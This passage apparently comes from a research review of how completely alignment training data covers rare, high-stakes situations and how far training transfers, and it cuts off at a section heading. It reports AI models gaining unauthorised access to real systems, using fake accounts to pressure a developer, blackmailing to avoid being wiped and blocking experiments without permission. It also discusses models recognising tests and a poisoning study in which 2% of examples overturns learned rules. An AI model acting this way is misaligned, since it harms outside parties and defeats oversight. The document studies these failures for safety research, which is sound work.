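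Synthetic prompts can cover a failing dam, or a tool planned for next month, before either appears in the logs, but someone has to think of the situation first, and the model may recognise the prompt as a test. OpenAI therefore keeps its targeted tests for rare, severe risks and uses simulation for the range of problems it expects in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could extend simulation to rarer failures, though only in situations that already appear somewhere in the logs.

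### Three sets of incidents from 2026

A team can also learn from real failures by taking a case where a model caused harm and checking whether its tests had included that situation. This check doesn't measure how often the situation happens.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, which Anthropic runs without the usual safeguards against misuse. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

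Something similar happened when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This time, the tester had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

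The third case involved an AI agent that OpenAI was testing. In July, the agent hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Earlier testing had partly anticipated the Claude incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames them on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, but that knowledge did not prevent the incidents. The Hugging Face attack seems to have been more of a surprise. X-Risk Daily reported that the attack caught officials unawares, and that OpenAI then slowed its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

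In the four incidents that Anthropic described first, a real situation seemed artificial. Test designers usually work on the opposite problem, making tests seem real. A list of scenario factors could easily omit whether the model has been given an accurate description of its environment. Replaying single replies to ChatGPT users would not have revealed any of these incidents either.

The incidents also show that a failure can be very rare overall but common in a particular situation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a group of transcripts it had missed, in which the models also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, far too rare for deployment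 simulation to measure. In AISI's test, the model overstepped in 21% of runs. The two figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined, but a developer who had thought of AISI's situation would have needed only a few dozen runs to find the problem.

Improved test results don't settle whether a fix works. Newer Claude models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

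Records of real incidents can also help a team choose what to write prompts about. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, collected some for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates agents' incidents on how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user intended and on how deceptive it was. A prompt set that tests only for lying would miss an agent that openly goes far beyond what the user intended.

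### METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and cites the results of its alignment assessment as one reason. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

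METR staff examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

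The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning gives little support for thinking that existing tests cover the rare situations. If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do much damage, gaps in its tests become more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

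Other developers have the same difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful models might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

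## How far training on some situations carries over to others

A developer can raise a model's score on an alignment test by training it on similar scenarios, but the model may still behave badly elsewhere. Training on one kind of situation can also improve behaviour in another kind that the data never contained, which researchers call transfer. If transfer were strong enough, the training data wouldn't need to include rare high-stakes situations. The fullest public evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests.

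### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In one of these tests, the model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models that failed threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude 4 did this. Its training to be helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or its other training might have encouraged it. The third, which they now think is largely right, is that the safety data was almost all chat without tools, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Such data had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

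Some of their evidence fits this explanation well. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied to the character and not to the situation. *Alignment Pretraining* cites Ji and colleagues, who found that models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also supports the idea that tools matter. Models that refused a prompt in text-only chat broke the rules on the same prompt once they had tools, and some wrote a refusal while making the forbidden tool call.

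The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without their new data. But they ran that reinforcement learning on environments chosen to reduce harmful behaviour, so this result doesn't rule out that training on coding or other skills contributes to misbehaviour.

### Near-copies of the test, and advice to users

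The team first trained the model on scenarios very like the test. Training on ordinary responses cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that reasoned openly about ethics cut it to about 3%. The best temporary instructions for producing these responses told the model to acknowledge its uncertainty, work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to people. Increasing the training set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens (word fragments) lowered the rate to about 1%.

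The team then trained on situations less like the test. In the "difficult advice" set, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight asks what to do. The assistant only gives advice, has no tools and faces no threat to itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice, one twenty-eighth the size of the largest honeypot set, also cut misbehaviour to about 1%.

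| Training data | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Honeypots with ordinary responses | 15% |
| Honeypots with ethical reasoning, 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypots with ethical reasoning, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not rewritten | 2% |
| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | 19% |

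The model trained on advice also scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit. Training on honeypots lowered the test scores without improving the audit results as much. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after training on synthetic honeypots. Yet in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

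The two sets differed in their responses as well as their prompts, so these results don't show that distant prompts work better than close ones. Claude rewrote every response in the advice set to fit the constitution, while the honeypot responses relied on temporary instructions alone. Without the rewriting, the advice set left misbehaviour at 19%. Honeypots with ordinary responses did better than that, and honeypots with temporary instructions reduced it to 3%, although those used about ten times as much text. The advice set may therefore have worked mainly because its responses were better. A fairer test of the prompts would rewrite the honeypot responses in the same way and use sets of the same size.

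The advice also shared a theme with the test. The pipeline that produced it started from a concern about models taking extreme action, and the user's temptation to evade oversight resembles the AI's temptation in the test. The experiment therefore shows transfer from advising to acting and from chat to tool use, within one moral theme. It doesn't show that training on advice about evading oversight would teach an agent what to do when it reaches a login screen and has no password.

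This case partly supports the argument for covering every situation, because a missing setting caused the original failure. But near-copies of the missing situation were not enough on their own to fix it, and conversations without that situation worked. Looking for missing settings is a good way to decide what to test, but the best repair may be data from other settings.

### Stories, documents and unused tools

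The team also trained on documents, which resemble the test even less. In one experiment, a pretrained model wrote 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution, and training on these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. The drop in blackmail from 65% to 19%, mentioned earlier, came from training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the constitution.

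One group of about 12,000 stories showed characters with good mental health, who set boundaries and stay calm in hard conversations. Many were simply about a difficult conversation with a user. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

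This kind of transfer takes a lot of text. Training on a mixture of more than 300 million tokens of documents, a hundred times the size of the advice set, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew. The results from the two datasets are not directly comparable, because the document experiments started from a model with much less safety training. A small Claude model trained on the documents kept its advantage through later reinforcement learning.

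Another experiment came closest to testing the missing setting directly. The team took reinforcement learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. They added descriptions of tools that were never needed and made the system prompts longer and more varied, but left the request unchanged. Mixing in these environments made misbehaviour on the honeypot tests fall faster, by a small but significant amount. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed. It does suggest that a developer can partly cover a missing setting with little effort by adding some of its features to existing prompts.

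Kutasov and colleagues tested for a finite set of failures, and they can't rule out harmful autonomous action in other scenarios. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why models learn the constitution better from documents than from chats. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

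In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from several companies in new scenarios and found new failures. In one simulation, an AI research agent objects to an experiment on another model's ability to describe itself. Several Claude models, including some trained with the methods above, blocked or altered the experiment without permission, though they told the team what they had done. A model that has stopped blackmailing people can therefore still override them for reasons it considers good. Because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

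### Measuring whether one kind can replace another

Anthropic's experiments compare a few datasets, so they don't show how a developer could predict transfer to a new situation. Ankush Checkervarty measured transfer more systematically in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, published in October 2026. Checkervarty trained activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, on synthetic conversations. The three types of probe detected high-stakes situations, potentially harmful replies, and whether a reply followed the user's instructions.

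The high-stakes task included four kinds of conversation: general chats, clinical documents, conversations between doctors and patients, and records of tool use. The instruction task had six, including ones where the assistant refused a harmless question, contradicted a passage the user supplied, or answered an earlier question instead of the latest one.

Checkervarty compared the tasks by their half-gain size, the number of training samples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 samples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instructions. When the probe trained only on the kind of conversation it would be tested on, the half-gain sizes were about 7, 7 and 11. Learning any single kind was therefore roughly as easy in all three tasks, so most of the gap does not seem to come from instruction-following being harder to recognise.

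The difference lay mostly in how well one kind could replace another, which Checkervarty measured in three ways:

- How many samples from the whole mixture does it take to match one sample of the right kind? If the kinds are interchangeable, the answer is one. If they are useless to each other, it is the number of kinds in the mixture.
- How much of the improvement remains after removing the right kind from the mixture?
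- How well does a probe trained on one kind recognise the others? This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

The table gives the medians for synthetic conversations, with those for real samples in brackets.

| Task | Mixed samples needed to match one of the right kind | Improvement left without the right kind | Score on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 1.2 (1.5) | 95% (95%) | 0.98 (0.87) |
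| Harmful replies | 2.1 (2.5) | 90% (76%) | 0.86 (0.75) |
| Following instructions | 5.3 (4.7) | 67% (51%) | 0.80 (0.59) |

A probe trained to detect high stakes in clinical documents can also detect them in ordinary chats, but a probe trained to detect needless refusals may fail to detect contradictions. Lack of transfer accounted for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between the instructions task and the other two tasks on synthetic conversations, and 66% on real ones.

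The third measure needs no records of real use, so a developer can calculate it before releasing a model. If T is the score on other kinds and K is the number of kinds, Checkervarty estimates the number of mixed samples needed to match one of the right kind as

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For real instruction samples, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The half-gain size for a single kind of real instruction was 17 samples, which implies about 87 for the whole mixture, compared with a measured 75. The formula is less reliable for synthetic samples. Its estimates were within a factor of two of the measured values for 12 of 14 kinds of real conversation but only 8 of 13 synthetic kinds, partly because synthetic conversations of different kinds resemble each other more than real ones do.

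Probes that transferred almost perfectly between synthetic kinds of conversation did not always do well on real ones. With 590 synthetic samples, the high-stakes probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on three kinds of real conversation but only 0.82 on records of tool use, even though the generator's instructions had described tool use as one of the kinds to write. Going from 80 to 590 synthetic samples raised the score by only 0.02. Probes trained on real records of tool use did much better, so the synthetic records must have lacked something the real ones had.

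These results are about detecting situations or replies of a given kind, not choosing how to act. A model can recognise high stakes and still make the wrong choice. For example, recognising that a dam might fail is easier than deciding whether to open its gates. The study also covers only three tasks. Its method could carry over to behaviour more easily than its numerical results.

### Deciding which situations count as different

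Any measure of coverage needs a rule for when two situations are different enough to count separately. One option is to use transfer, counting two situations as the same if examples of one can replace examples of the other in training. A team could then not inflate its coverage by splitting ordinary use into finer kinds, because kinds with interchangeable examples would count as one.

A team could apply the rule by leaving out one kind at a time. Let q₀ be the rate of misbehaviour in that kind before training, q₁ the rate after training on everything, and q₂ the rate after training on everything except that kind. The share of the improvement that the other kinds provide is

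(q₀ − q₂) ÷ (q₀ − q₁)

Suppose an agent deletes files without approval in 40% of tests before training and 2% after training on every kind of scenario. If the rate after training is 4% when the data contains no deletion scenarios, training on the other kinds achieves 36 of the 38 percentage points of improvement, or about 95%. Suppose the agent also guesses passwords at login screens in 40% of tests before training and 2% after full training. If leaving out login screens raises the rate after training to 30%, the other kinds achieve only 10 of the 38 points, or about 26%. The training data therefore needs prompts about login screens much more than it needs prompts about file deletion.

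How different two situations look is a poor substitute for measuring how far training on one carries over to the other. In Checkervarty's study, the kinds of conversation were about equally distinct inside the model in all three tasks, yet they could replace each other in one task and not in another. None of 118 simpler measurements, taken before generating any synthetic data, predicted the half-gain size better than knowing which task it was. A developer who counts scenario factors or internal features may therefore separate situations that a model learns together, or group some that it learns separately.

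Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusal did barely better than guessing on the other kinds of instruction, but the other kinds together provided 85% of the improvement on needless refusal. Transfer also depends on the responses. Advice data with rewritten responses replaced honeypots as well as the best honeypot data did, while advice data without the rewriting was almost useless.

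Leaving out each of 20 kinds of situation in turn takes 20 extra training runs. A developer would probably do these on a smaller model and hope that the results hold for the larger one. Even if a high share of the improvement carries over, that may not be enough when the stakes are high. In the example above, leaving out deletion scenarios preserved 95% of the improvement but doubled the failure rate from 2% to 4%, which might be acceptable for a shared calendar but not for a dam. The team can also only measure transfer to kinds of situation it can test, which excludes any that nobody has listed.

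### Principles without demonstrations

Developers hope that a model taught principles will apply them in situations the training prompts don't cover. They try to achieve this with alignment midtraining, which trains the model on documents about the intended values after pretraining and before training on demonstrations of good behaviour.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this, they had trained one model on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Because the conversations fitted both explanations,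 the documents determined which one each model carried over to new subjects.

The team then applied the method to tests in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The fine-tuning data was single-turn chat. Training on documents about the intended values and then fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. The documents discussed self-preservation directly, so the models had already encountered the theme of the tests, though not the setting.

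They also compared explaining the reasons for each of five rules with adding many specific sub-rules. Both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, such cases fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules. This favours explaining principles over trying to list every case.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues, is much less encouraging. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crews. A model read 190 million tokens about charter-following dispatchers, then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the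 training examples, or 2%, with cases in which the cheapest crew was chosen over the crew required by the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

In conversation, both versions showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

Only the 164 conflicting cases, 2% of the examples, showed which approach to prefer, so the documents are less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. In real training, rare situations are often the only ones that provide this information. An agent that pursues its task regardless of its permissions and one that respects them behave identically until they meet a barrier. A few badly graded examples of a barrier, such as Anthropic's login screens, could therefore outweigh a great deal of text about good character. This is a strong reason to include rare situations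 in training and to check their grading carefully.

The researchers also tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. The fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, and the models followed those five almost perfectly even when they had not read the documents. For the other two rules, reading the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was even smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them.

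In a second experiment, the researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning on some of its rules made models less likely to follow the rules missing from the training examples. Most conditions had only one training run, and assigning crews is far simpler than the work of a real agent. Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

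In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing aligned actions, and another copy on documents about misaligned actions. Both copies then received further training in reasoning but none in safety. The first copy behaved better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On most chat tests the two were about equal, and on agent tests neither differed from a model trained on no such documents. This fits the finding of Li, Wichers and colleagues that documents work much better when later training demonstrates the behaviour.

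Training on one subject can also carry over to others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of synthetic conversation data to OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning mixture. Each conversation tested a trait such as honesty or openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of training without this data. When the added conversations were all about health, the model also became less prone to deception and reward hacking in other areas. Its results on health still improved when the added conversations excluded health and science.

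Results from work on agents are similar. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) trained agents to resist attacks that use file-system tools, then tested them with eight other sets of tools. Attacks succeeded in 41% to 63% of cases overall before training, and in at most 13.3% with any of the new tool sets afterwards.

A trait such as honesty seems to transfer between subjects more easily than one specific rule transfers to another. This is plausible because the right act at a login screen may depend on a rule about permission that a model could not work out from honesty alone. None of these studies measures transfer to a disaster that is absent from both training and testing, so relying on transfer there means extrapolating from milder failures.

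### Should developers train on the gravest scenarios?

If transfer is unreliable, a developer could add examples of the gravest decisions to the training data. Seth Herd argued for this in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026. Herd, who used to build neural network models of the brain, compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five prongs may recognise one with four, but a two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further from its training. Herd thinks that running the world well would be a similarly large step from a chatbot's training.

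Herd proposes generating many versions of critical decisions. In one, a user argues persuasively that a disaster will follow unless the model helps to copy itself out of its developer's control. In another, the model realises that it could influence people to run the world in a way that almost everyone would prefer. Herd would also vary irrelevant details, such as context and length, and expects that including a small share of such examples would have little downside. But Herd warns that this could backfire if what the examples teach contradicts the rest of the training, because a model that reasons well might notice the conflict and resolve it the wrong way.

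Readers objected that Anthropic had already tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model had become better at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers found internal features that responded to how artificial blackmail scenarios were, and that these features had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed such features, misbehaviour rose in some cases, though the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a similar result at OpenAI, where training against scheming cut it about thirtyfold in o3 and o4-mini while the models became more aware of their situation.

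It isn't clear that training on grave scenarios caused the test awareness, because o3 began to mention tests more often during training that included no alignment scenarios. The worry also applies to training data unlike the tests. OpenAI's researchers caution that documents about AI alignment might improve test results by making a model more alert to tests, and they did not control for this.

Another reader doubted that anyone knows which dimensions of a situation matter to a model, and added that there are so many dimensions that even a somewhat broader training set would have its examples spread far more thinly. Measuring transfer partly addresses this, because it shows which variations a model already handles and which need examples. In response to the bad news about Sonnet 4.5, one participant said that avoiding the important situations and hoping that unimportant ones would cover them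 was not a great strategy either.

Training on a scenario also spoils it as a test. Kutasov and colleagues keep their blackmail tests out of the training data for current models so that improvement on those tests is evidence of transfer. A team could train experimental models the same way, leaving out a different group of high-stakes scenarios each time, to find the training method that transfers best. It could then use that method to train its release model on every scenario it knows to be dangerous, but it would have to write new scenarios to test that model.

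## Auditing whether alignment training data is complete

By testing its model on new scenarios, a developer learns how well the training carried over, but outsiders still don't know which situations the training data contained. An outside reviewer would want to find the serious situations missing from the data and learn whether the model misbehaves in them. There is no established procedure for this. The steps below combine methods from software testing, vehicle safety and alignment research, and nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole sequence.

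1. The developer states what the model is for, which tools it may use and which harms would be gravest.
2. The reviewer lists the factors that vary between situations, and people who had no part in writing the prompts extend the list.
3. A labelling model gives every prompt its factor values, and people measure how often the labels are wrong.
4. The reviewer reports the missing combinations in order of stakes, instead of giving a single percentage.
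5. The reviewer tests the model on new prompts for a sample of the gaps.
6. After a serious incident, the reviewer checks whether the list included that situation, corrects the list and repeats the audit.

### Deciding what the data should contain

Training data can be complete only for a particular purpose. An assistant that suggests recipes doesn't need training on dam controls, while a general model that customers can connect to almost anything might. The developer should therefore write down the tools and permissions it intends to support before anyone examines the data. Otherwise it will be tempted to define the purpose by what the data contains.

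The people who extend the list of factors should know the work the model will do. A grid engineer or a hospital pharmacist will think of dangers that a prompt writer wouldn't. If they make their own list before seeing the developer's, the overlap between the two gives a rough estimate of how many factors both have missed. Suppose the developer lists 20 factors and the experts list 15, with 10 on both lists. The experts found half of the developer's factors, so their 15 may be about half of all the factors there are:

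total factors ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different factors, which leaves about five that nobody has named. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to overlook the same things. Two lists from the same language model would probably overlap almost completely, which would wrongly suggest that nothing was missing.

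### How wrong labels fill an empty cell

Each combination of factor values is a cell that the data either fills or leaves empty. Suppose a set of 20,000 prompts includes 1,000 about an unsupervised power-grid controller that could do damage repairable only at great cost, but none in which the same controller could do permanent damage. If the labelling model mislabels the repairable damage as permanent 5% of the time, it puts 50 prompts in the empty cell. The audit would then report 50 examples of one of the most serious situations on the list when the data has none, even though the labels for this cell would be right for 99.75% of the prompts.

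Checking a random sample is unlikely to expose the problem. A sample of 500 prompts would contain one or two of the 50 mislabelled ones on average, and would have a 28% chance of containing none. Even if the reviewer found one, a single error in 500 would look like an excellent result. Reading every prompt in any grave cell with few examples is better, and 50 prompts take an afternoon at most.

Some cells have too many prompts to read. If N is the number of prompts in the whole set, R the number the model assigns to the cell, h the share of true examples it recognises and f the share of other prompts it wrongly includes, then

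true number ≈ (R − fN) ÷ (h − f)

With h at 90% and f at 0.25%, a cell with 410 labelled prompts has about 401 true ones. An error in f hardly matters for a cell this full, since an f of 0.15% would raise the estimate only to 423. For a cell with 60 labelled prompts, however, the same change raises the estimate from 11 to 33, and an f of 0.35% gives a negative number. The correction therefore fails for nearly empty cells, which matter most to the audit.

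The labelling model can also miss true examples, which makes a filled cell look empty. The reviewer can measure this by mixing in prompts that experts wrote for known cells and counting how many the model labels correctly. This error is less dangerous because it usually leads only to some unnecessary new prompts.

*Fixing It in Post* (2025) gives an example of doubtful labels. The study used Llama-Guard 2, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, to check two public training datasets, and it flagged 2.6% of Tulu and 0.9% of SmolTalk as unsafe. One flagged example was medical advice, which the classifier treats as a violation even when the advice appears harmless. A reviewer who used such flags to show that a dataset included dangerous situations could be counting ordinary answers about health. Zhang and colleagues also warn that using language models to score or filter data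 introduces biases specific to the model. The labelling model should therefore come from a different family than the generator, although both may still miss some of the same problems.

### Reporting and testing the gaps

The five-factor list of agent scenarios had 640 possible triples of values. If 621 of them appear in the data, overall coverage is 97%. But suppose reviewers had rated 40 triples as the gravest before they saw any results, and 12 of the 19 missing triples are among those 40. Coverage of the gravest triples is then only 70%. The audit should report that figure first, then name the 12 missing triples. Sorting the triples into a few broad levels of harm is enough, and it avoids false precision about how much harm would come from disasters that have never happened.

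The next step is to find out whether the gaps matter. The reviewer should test every gap in the most serious group and a random sample of the others, using prompts from experts or a different generator. The reviewer should also test some filled cells for comparison. If the model misbehaves in 6% of runs in the gaps and 2% in the filled cells, the map is probably a good guide to which prompts the developer should write next. If the rates are the same, either training carries over well to the gaps or the factors have little to do with misbehaviour, and the developer would gain little by filling cells just to raise the score. All of these results could understate misbehaviour if the model recognises the prompts as tests.

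After an incident, the reviewer can find out what the audit got wrong. If the situation involved a factor that nobody had listed, the list needs revising. If the list had a cell for the situation but the data had no examples of it, the developer knew about the gap or should have. If the data had plenty of examples, the responses or the grading are more likely to be at fault.

New test scenarios, like incidents, can reveal situations that an audit has missed. About a year after the first tests for blackmail, Lynch and colleagues found models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers in new simulations. An audit built around the original tests might have had no category for coaching a whistleblower.

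### Choosing a measure

The reviewer's choice of measures will depend largely on what the developer is willing to share.

| Measure | Access needed | Gap it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor combinations | Prompts and a labelling model | A listed combination with no examples | It omits unlisted factors, and wrong labels can fill empty cells |
| Internal features | Prompts, model weights and a feature dictionary | A concept that nobody thought to list | The score depends on the threshold and ignores the quality of responses |
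| Missing mass | The generator's unfiltered output and consistent labels | Kinds of prompt the generator can write but hasn't yet | A narrow generator gets a good score |
| Match with real use | Prompts and records of real conversations | Situations that users bring and the data lacks | Records contain few rare events and nothing about future tools |
| Transfer | Training data, the means to retrain and a test for each kind | Situations that other examples can't replace | Results from a small model may not hold for a large one |

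A reviewer with access to the prompts alone can start with factor combinations. A second measure is more useful if it has a different weakness from the first. For example, a sample of real conversations could reveal a factor that both expert lists had missed, while a more accurate labelling model could not. Someone who can only send messages to the finished model can't use any of the measures in the table, but can still test the model's behaviour in situations from an independent list.

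### Removing situations on purpose

A developer could apply the idea of mutation testing to training data by deliberately creating a gap. It would remove the prompts for one kind of situation and retrain the model, as it would to measure transfer, then check whether the model behaves worse in that situation. The developer should replace the removed prompts with the same number of others to keep the dataset the same size, and repeat the training with different random seeds.

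If removing examples from the alignment data worsens the model's behaviour, those examples were useful and the test can detect their absence. If behaviour doesn't worsen, other examples may have taught the model the same thing, or the test may be too weak to reveal the damage. Software testers face the same uncertainty in mutation testing when their tests still pass after they deliberately change the code. Running the test on a model with no alignment training can settle it. If that model passes too, the test can't be used to evaluate the data.

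The method needs many runs when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 1,100 runs of each model. For a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, it would need about 235,000.

No published experiment seems to do exactly this with alignment prompts. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a small Mistral model that was trained only to be helpful and complied with most harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 examples of ordinary help and 500 of good responses to harmful requests. The broad version used many kinds of harmful request. One narrow version used only requests about harassment, excluding any that also concerned weapons. Another used only requests about illegal acts, excluding any that also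 concerned misinformation. The team repeated this with four constitutions based on different ethical views, so the table gives ranges of harmful responses.

| Kind of request tested | No safety examples | Many kinds of example | One other kind, with overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 7.6–13.8% | 31.9–44.3% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 3.0–24.1% | 13.3–28.9% |

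Much of the training carried over to other kinds of requests. Harassment examples alone gave 60% to 78% of the improvement on chemical and biological requests, and examples about illegal acts gave 78% to 93% of the improvement on misinformation. But models trained on a narrow range of examples still gave two to five times as many harmful responses to chemical and biological requests as models trained on a broad range.

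The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing one kind of harmful request, because the narrow models' training data lacked every other kind as well. The models trained on illegal acts also complicate the result, because they did about as well on chemical and biological requests as the broad models, with harmful response rates between 4.8% and 14.3%. Del Pinal and colleagues had not filtered weapons out of that training set, and the chemical and biological test included questions such as where to buy party drugs, so the two probably overlapped. A few related examples may have been enough, but the experiment can't confirm this.

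Other removal experiments suggest that the most important data may be data a safety reviewer would overlook. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a method for restoring safety to models that have lost it through fine-tuning. Training on the full data, which covered 18 domains, left a harmful response rate of 0.05%. Removing any one of three groups of domains (dialogue, mathematics and code, or reading and question answering) never raised the rate above 0.15%, but removing ordinary instruction-following data raised it to 4.88%. That last removal took out six domains, however, while the others took out two or three each, so some of the difference may be due to the amount of data.

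*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) removed kinds of reasoning, rather than kinds of situation, from its training documents. The full set included reasoning about a request's intent, the knowledge involved and the likely consequences. Attacks on a small Qwen model trained with all three succeeded 10.9% of the time on average across two benchmarks. The rate rose to 16.7% without the reasoning about knowledge, 19.2% without intent and 21.9% without consequences. Counting the situations in the data could miss such a gap, because the requests could stay the same.

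The same work varied the share of unsafe prompts from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Only a 25% share kept successful attacks below 9% and needless refusals below 10% while preserving most of the model's usefulness. Adding dangerous situations until every cell is full could therefore make a model worse if they crowd out other training data.

Removing data to learn its value predates these experiments. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe, removed its safety, real-chat, persona and mathematics data one at a time and found that the safety data was largely independent of the rest. Because it removed all the safety data at once, the experiment doesn't show which situations within that data mattered.

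A reviewer who can't retrain a model can still test the audit. Someone else secretly deletes one kind of situation from a copy of the data, and the reviewer checks whether the audit finds the gap. Like error seeding in software, this test is biased towards faults that are easy to find.

### When developers aim for the score

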